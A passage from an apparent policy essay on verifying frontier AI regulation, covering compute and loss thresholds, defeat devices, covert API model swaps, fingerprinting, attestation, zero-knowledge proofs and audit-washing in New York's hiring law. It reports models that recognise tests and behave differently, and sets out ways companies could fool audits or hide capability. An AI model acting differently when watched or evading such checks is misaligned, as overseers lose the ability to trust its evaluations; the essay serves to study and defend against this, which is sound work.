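Companies do most of these things for ordinary commercial reasons. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and a model that reasons at length gives better answers. A proxy can therefore stop tracking what it is meant to measure without anyone gaming it. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, *pretraining*, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, wrote with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. OpenAI then trained models to reason. Its o1 model scored 77% on a set of graduate-level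 science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. (OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so the comparison is an informed guess.) In 2024 Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to ignore the later stages of training, partly because they used so little compute. Their advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it soon became outdated.

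### What falls below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that many had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a LessWrong post (backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training.

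The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to both companies and individual models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. It must then provide a release report and a risk summary for each model above the threshold, but not for its other models.

Anthropic is probably still covered, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and one commenter on the forum post inferred that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. If so, Anthropic must keep a safety framework and report on those models. The state laws don't require a release report, a risk summary or an assessment of internal use for the rest of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier. If one of these other models escaped its developer's control, that would not count as a critical safety incident. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models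 anyway, but no state law would stop it from leaving out an awkward test or not publishing a card for a model below the threshold.

A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations could earn billions of dollars a year from models as capable as some of Anthropic's best and have no obligations under any of the three laws, including the Illinois audit.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but none of the states'. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and amend the threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold.

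Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models to stay below the threshold, and Kaplan volunteered the information. More efficient training is enough to explain why they fell below it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, so a fixed threshold would no longer cover it within two years.

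David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed lower cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about a hundred times below the level of leading models. Kaplan's figures undercut the comparison with leading models, at least for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models were less than ten times above that cutoff, if they were above it at all. The concern about smaller developers still holds, because as training gets cheaper, a lower cutoff will cover more companies that have neither dangerous models nor compliance departments. A revenue test, which the states already apply to most duties, would protect those companies without exempting a rich one that trains efficiently.

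### Pretraining loss as a limit

Some developers have proposed measuring what training achieves instead of what goes into it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69. Loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, so it is also called log-perplexity.

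In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, so loss could give developers a shared measure of progress no matter how much of the research AI does. He proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data, but says he does not know what they will be.

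Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains in efficiency. A model trained with a better method and little compute has a low loss even if it used too few operations for the state laws to cover it. Loss also reflects recent changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

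Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss figures but was more sceptical. He called loss an excellent research tool, but said a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other measures would have to offset. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's data support his assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

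Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference and the incentive to divide text differently to change the score.

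That correction would not prevent other tricks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but a company could do something subtler. If a model's average loss is 0.70 and the company raises the loss by 10 on one token in a hundred, the average rises to 0.80. This would hide more than four years of progress at the older rate, or about eight months at the recent one. Until now, developers have wanted a low loss because it meant a better model. A limit would give them their first reason to want a high one, which is the situation Goodhart warned about.

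Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support Pachocki's proposal. They think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, that outsiders would notice the worst abuses, and that developers could then improve the standard. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party as judge, and the proposal does not name one. The judge would need technical auditors who could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities would jump if the limit were lifted or broken.

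### What makes a metric harder to game

The closer a metric is to the harm, the less likely it is to diverge from it. A trial that measures whether novices can complete laboratory work with a model's help is closer to the danger of a biological weapon than a multiple-choice virology test, and much harder to pass by memorising answers. But the trial is slow and expensive, cannot measure the harm itself, and requires a finished model. For this reason, Heim and Koessler kept compute as the first filter, though they considered capability tests a better guide to risk. A regulator can combine the two by setting a low compute threshold that triggers a trial, then using the trial's results to choose the safeguards.

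If a regulator uses several measures, a company has to game all of them. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the rules. A developer can save compute by paying people to write training data, but this raises the cost, and it can save money by having machines write the data, but this takes more compute. If the regulator averages the measures, a company can offset a bad result with a good one that was easier to get. Letting any single bad result trigger scrutiny prevents this but causes more false alarms. With five independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, about 23% of safe models will fail at least one.

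Companies have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic chose the three measures and did the measuring itself, though it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

Tests that a company cannot see in advance make tuning less productive, which was the change that worked in the numerical example. Bevan and Hood drew a similar lesson from the hospitals and recommended more uncertainty about what officials would measure and when. But if the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can record the questions during the test, so the testers need either a steady supply of new questions or a machine that the company cannot observe. New questions also make this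 year's scores harder to compare with last year's. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticising a bad test, which is unfair to a company that fails it. Publishing retired questions solves part of this problem.

When outsiders do the measuring, the company cannot choose which runs to count or report. Surveys of patients at the English hospitals found that fewer had left within four hours than the hospitals' own figures implied. But an outside evaluator of an AI company needs access to confidential material, and the company will want something in return. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic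 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for conclusions they cannot check.

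## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An outside evaluator can test a product thoroughly and still learn little about it if the product behaves differently after the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory, with the car stationary on rollers. The driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds and never needed to steer, so a car's software could recognise the test. In normal driving, Volkswagen's software switched to a separate "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's account in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020).

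The tests that exposed this were meant to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the United States as evidence, and hired an engine research centre at West Virginia University to test them. The centre's own timeline, CAFEE (2019), dates the tests to the spring of 2013. Its engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked at the centre, put the project's award at about $69,000.

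The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the device in September 2015, almost 16 months after the centre delivered its report. The device was in 590,000 US vehicles, according to ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017).

The cars passed the laboratory test, so if the law had required only a pass, the carmaker would have gamed the rule without breaking it. But US law also banned *defeat devices*, defined as equipment that weakens the emission controls in conditions a driver could expect in normal use. The three state AI laws contain no equivalent. Their ban on misleading statements comes closest, but it applies only if the company says something misleading.

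European regulators had specified their laboratory test in detail so that anyone could reproduce the results, which also made the test easy to recognise. Even a small change to the test can expose a car that relies on recognising it. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through the European test with the speeds altered by less than 14 km/h, and it emitted 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide. The EU also added a test on public roads, which new models have had to pass since September 2017. Traffic, weather and route differ each time, so the software has no fixed pattern to detect. The results also vary more, so regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times.

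### The Llama 4 that Meta entered

Meta achieved a similar effect without any software to detect the test. In April 2025 it entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena, the public ranking now called LMArena. The model came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) found that the ranked version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

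Meta had labelled the model experimental, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. This was therefore gaming in the strict sense. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. LMArena's published policy is to keep a listed public model on the site for at least two weeks and to require companies that host someone else's model to track versions. Those rules make it easier to compare versions, but they don't prove that a company serves the same model elsewhere.

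*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes treating both the Volkswagen and Meta cases as defeat devices. Its definition requires something that distinguishes testing from use, a concealed change of behaviour, and a better result in the test than in use. It does not require intent, so a regulator would not have to prove what executives were thinking. But the definition fits Meta's case less well than Volkswagen's, because Meta put the word "experimental" in the model's name.

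### Swapping a model after the test

Anyone could download the ordinary Llama 4, so outsiders could compare the two versions. But most frontier models stay on the company's servers, and customers reach them through an *API*, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text without showing which model produced it. After a test, the company could switch to a smaller model, to a *quantised* copy that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, or to the same model with different instructions. It might do so for ordinary reasons, such as handling heavy traffic or fixing a safety flaw. California's SB 53 requires a new report only if the developer has substantially modified the model, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has.

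Unannounced changes seem to be common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 API connections to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 connections. They could not tell whether a provider had changed the model or only the equipment running it. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied, but neither would give details.

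Some swaps are disclosed and intended to make a model safer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters screened every prompt and blocked some about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Depending on the settings, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions if Opus 4.8 answered those Fable 5 refused, and 56% if refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems. An evaluator therefore has to record the filters, instructions and fallback model as well as the main model's name.

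Covert substitution is hard for customers to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several methods:

- Software trained to recognise writing styles did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantised copy, although earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart about 98% of the time.
- Asking a model for its name was unreliable, because a hidden instruction could change the reply.
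- Benchmark scores barely changed. A large version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for large models, but it failed when the copy answered only a fifth of the requests.
- *Log probabilities*, the numbers that show how likely the model considered each possible next token, gave the strongest signal. Many providers do not disclose them, and they also vary slightly with the hardware.

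Swapping in a different model is a cruder substitution than using a quantised copy, and easier to catch. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections from resellers of unofficial access to well-known models. On 11 of them, the answers matched the profile of a different model from the one advertised. These resellers have less reputation to lose than a frontier developer, so this rate is weak evidence of how often developers swap models.

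### Audits that the company can shape

A company can also leave its product unchanged and influence what the auditor sees. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library to judge how well the company dealt with scam advertisements. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the most common searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta replied that there were fewer scams because it had also removed the ads from its platforms. That is true of the ads it deleted, but regulators could no longer learn much from their searches about the ads that remained.

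A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) analyses fairness tests in which a model accepts or rejects people from two groups. Suppose the auditor submits 400 cases, 200 from each group, and the difference in acceptance rates is one percentage point above the permitted maximum. The company can pass by changing two answers (1% of 200). Similarly, if a model has to refuse a certain share of 400 dangerous requests and falls one percentage point short, the company can pass by changing four answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the answers from a single audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the threshold. The auditor needs another source of information that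 the company does not control.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test. The company answers a much larger set of questions, say 2,000, and can no longer change its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them through a form of encryption that conceals which ones. Some of the 400 are *canaries*, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from the public service. By the researchers' formula, the company could be 95% sure of passing if it changed

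(0.01 + √(2 ln(4/0.05) / 200)) × 1,000 ≈ 220

of the 2,000 answers, though fewer might be enough. With five canaries, each with an 80% chance of escaping the company's notice, the probability of catching the manipulation rises from 2% to 37%.

The method helps because the company can't predict the sample and so needs a safety margin. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing could change about 10 of the 2,000 answers, the same share as 2 in 400, and its risk of being caught would again be about 2%. The method therefore works only if failing an audit has serious consequences and the company can't just try again.

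A model can also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it, because some models recognise that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, examined dangerous tasks in which the model's reasoning could be read. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases when it had to respond once, and in 6% when it controlled the robot continuously. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the cases in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, although the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. Models may also often suspect a test without showing it in their visible reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when the UK's AI Security Institute asked it afterwards, but it had mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*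 (2026). Proof that the company serves the tested model does not solve this problem, because the same model can behave differently in a test and in use.

### Fingerprinting the tested model

An evaluator can record a statistical profile of a model's answers during the test and later compare the live service with it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token, which cost about $0.14 a year for each connection. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. But it requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the working connections on a large marketplace disclosed.

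Methods that use only the text have improved since Cai and colleagues tested them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. It uses 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in the company's trials on medium-sized open models. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method also needs a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so only an auditor with access to the weights could use it on a closed model.

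A fingerprint mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what or why, and a match is only weak evidence that nothing has. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through three resellers, even though its fingerprint matched at all three. A company could also recognise the monitoring requests and send only those to the original model.

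### Unannounced sampling from the live service

The closest equivalent of an on-road emissions test is to buy access as an ordinary customer. The evaluator uses accounts that the company can't link to it, spreads the requests over time and writes new questions, because a company can recognise published ones. The answers show how the service treats requests that look like everyone else's. If the company sends 1% of requests to an unsafe substitute, and the evaluator can recognise its answers, 300 random requests will catch at least one with a probability of

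1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A few hundred short requests are cheap to run even on a frontier model, so most of the expense is in writing the questions and judging the answers. Tasks that take the model hours cost much more to run.

Sampling cannot reach models that a company uses only internally. It is also poorly suited to testing the most dangerous capabilities, because a request for help with a pathogen looks suspicious from any account. Filters may block the request, or the company may close the account. The evaluator would then learn that a safeguard worked on that request, but not what the model could do without the safeguard.

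### Secure hardware

Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip calculates a *hash* of the model and software inside, a short code that changes if any part of them changes, and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a safety test that works this way and demonstrates it on Llama 3.1. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the questions, and the hardware runs the test and signs the result. The auditor can reuse the questions because the company never sees them, and the company doesn't have to show the auditor its model's weights.

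The signature proves that a particular model produced a particular result. If the live service runs on similar hardware, customers can check that its hash matches the tested system's. The hash has to cover the filters and instructions too, or the company could change them without changing the hash. Attestation doesn't cover traffic that the company sends to other machines, so somebody still has to sample the service. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company keeps the machines in its own buildings, where it could physically tamper with them.

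The computing overhead is modest, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, secure mode reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. Frontier models run on many chips at once, which could increase the overhead. Companies would also have to agree to use the system, or a law would have to require it.

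### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data used in it. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a code that ties the company to specific weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that the committed model produced a given answer, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the company or a chip manufacturer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a model's score on a set of test texts. If governments or developers adopted the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, a regulator could use such a proof to check the loss a company reports.

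The proof does not show that the model is safe or that the test was good. It doesn't show that customers get the committed model either, unless the company also provides proofs for the answers they receive, which currently takes far too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an established system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method creates and checks a proof in milliseconds, but it examines only one path through the network's calculations, so a single check can miss a change elsewhere.

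zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A model can process a finished answer in a single run, so an auditor who asks for proofs afterwards might need only one per answer.

An auditor could run spot checks by demanding proof that the tested model produced particular answers. The company would keep a record of its answers, and the auditor would pick some at random for proof. Since the company could not know which answers the auditor would pick, it would risk exposure each time it used a substitute. If it used a substitute for 1% of answers, checking 300 would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching it. At 803 seconds per proof, that would take about 67 hours of computing. Proofs for the largest models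 would take much longer because those models have many times more parameters.

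## Audits that give false assurance

An honest audit of the right system can still mislead the public, because people may think the result covers more than the auditor checked. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, calls this danger *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. It warns that a poor audit can falsely assure people that a company complies with laws and norms, and can even help excuse the harm that audits exist to prevent.

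Audit-washing can happen in several ways. An audit may be too narrow for its name, as when a "safety audit" tests whether a model helps with biological weapons but not whether it could escape control. Auditors may lack agreed criteria, so two of them can examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. The law may let a company decide whether it needs an audit at all. Or the company may advertise a careful report on one question as the answer to a bigger one.

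New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must have the software independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use it.

### What the hiring audits measure

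The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software advances. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the software.

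The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. One audit of software used by NBC lists 23 ratios. The lowest is 0.82, for Native American men. The law calls this a "bias audit", but it does not require auditors to look at age or disability.

When software gives applicants a score and leaves the cutoff to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, so the audit ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, about 4% of the lower-scoring group and 6% of the other get an interview, a ratio of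 about 0.66, which is well below four-fifths.

The city's rules specify what to calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the formula caused confusion. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls AI auditing in general "muddled and imprecise".

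### Why a missing audit proved nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search by 155 Cornell University students for the documents the law requires. In the autumn of 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

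The figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a CV 25% therefore needs an audit. If it raises the interview to 45% and lowers the CV to 15%, it probably no longer needs one, even though it uses the same software and gives the score the same weight.

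Outsiders cannot see these weights. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, some of them lawful. The employer may not use such software, may have decided the law doesn't cover it, or may have put the report where the students failed to find it. It may also have had an audit and kept the result to itself, which would be a breach. The researchers call this uncertainty *null compliance*. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

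Employers also had a reason to keep a bad result private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report by the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute based on about 15 interviews with auditors, describes clients who commissioned audits and then did not publish them, and clients who preferred to wait and see whether the city would enforce the law. One interviewee said that employers can use the loophole in the law's definition by saying that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something".

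Groves could find only about 20 published audits by March 2024, in a city with some 200,000 employers. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since many small employers have no screening software. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because the number of employers that use such software is unknown.

A law can require every company above a visible threshold, such as a number of employees, to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. A missing document would then be a breach, and a false statement could be one too.

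### What the published audits left out

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Some audits left out more applicants than they included.

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women are selected, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and that another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and none were selected, the women's selection rate would be 45/140 ≈ 0.32 and their ratio 0.64. If all 40 were selected, the rate would be 85/140 ≈ 0.61 and the ratio 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong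 to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were divided among the groups like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results contained no information about the software. The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same product. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants, and readers often cannot tell.

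The published ratios look better when counted individually than when counted by audit. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The later collection was much larger, but both findings could be true of the same audits. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 and an audit reports 23 independent ratios, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.977²³ ≈ 41%. An employer can truthfully advertise that nearly all of its ratios are acceptable, even though about half of all audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

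Some companies claimed much more than that. One software vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

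### The city's own checks

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's public hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

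The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The 17 problems are potential breaches that the department has not confirmed, but they suggest that even employers willing to publish often fell short. They are not evidence about employers that did not publish an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. The department refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of looking for violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Its claim about violations is therefore weak, because a department that waits for complaints and does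 not receive most of them would see little evidence of violations however many there were.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### The Karachi factory

Clear criteria and a broad scope do not prevent audit-washing if the evidence is poor. On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, where workers found exits locked and windows barred. About three weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers fire safety as well as wages, working hours and child labour. A local subcontractor had inspected the factory for RINA.

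A Pakistani court later ruled the fire arson and convicted two men, so the inspectors could not have been expected to prevent it. But the locked exits made it far deadlier, and checking exits is a basic part of a fire inspection. The managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit, and the inspectors may then have accurately reported what they saw. Even so, an SA8000 certificate is normally valid for three years, and buyers abroad had no way of knowing how long the doors had stayed open.

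An audit of a factory or a test of an AI model needs a stated period of validity, and someone has to check during that period that conditions have not changed.

### What an informative audit statement contains

An audit statement is informative if a reader can tell what would have made it false. The auditor therefore has to specify which version of which system was audited, the criteria it had to meet, the period the conclusion covers and the evidence behind it. A vague safety framework cannot supply the criteria, because almost any tests would satisfy it.

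Readers also need to know how hard the auditor looked. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion, for example that a company's figures for its carbon emissions are correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does much less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem odd, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the figures are wrong. Neither is a guarantee. (Proposed AI Assurance Levels adapt this idea to frontier developers.)

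The difference matters because both auditors' clients can advertise themselves as "independently audited". An auditor who spends a week reading a developer's documents may honestly report finding no sign of a danger that the documents don't mention.

Take the claim "independently audited for safety". A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with all names and figures invented:

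> From 3 to 28 March 2028, Northgate Assurance tested version 4.1 of the Corvid model with the filters and instructions that customers receive. The criterion required the system to give usable help in no more than 1% of attempts at the 120 tasks in the second edition of the state's cyberattack test. Northgate wrote the prompts, made 6,000 attempts on the live service and judged every answer. It found usable help in 22 attempts (0.37%). In Northgate's opinion, with reasonable assurance, the system met the criterion. Northgate did not examine biological weapons, loss of control, internal use or the model without filters. The developer paid for the audit. This opinion expires on 31 March 2029, or earlier if the developer changes the model, filters or instructions.

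A second auditor could repeat this test and get a different number. A journalist could ask why the developer was still quoting the opinion after releasing version 4.2. Customers could see that the audit had not covered biological weapons, which the original phrase seemed to include. The statement doesn't prove that the developer treated Northgate's accounts like everyone else's, so somebody would still have to sample the service covertly. The statement is also too long for an advertisement, but a rule could allow a short version, such as "met the state's cyberattack criterion, March 2028", with a link to the full text.

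### Early audits and the case for a standards board

One of Groves's interviewees defended Local Law 144 as "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to come before the good ones. Some evidence supports this view. The law gave auditors a standard test, and auditors told Groves that it had led some clients to adopt better practices in general. The published reports also made it possible to discover how many applicants were missing from them.

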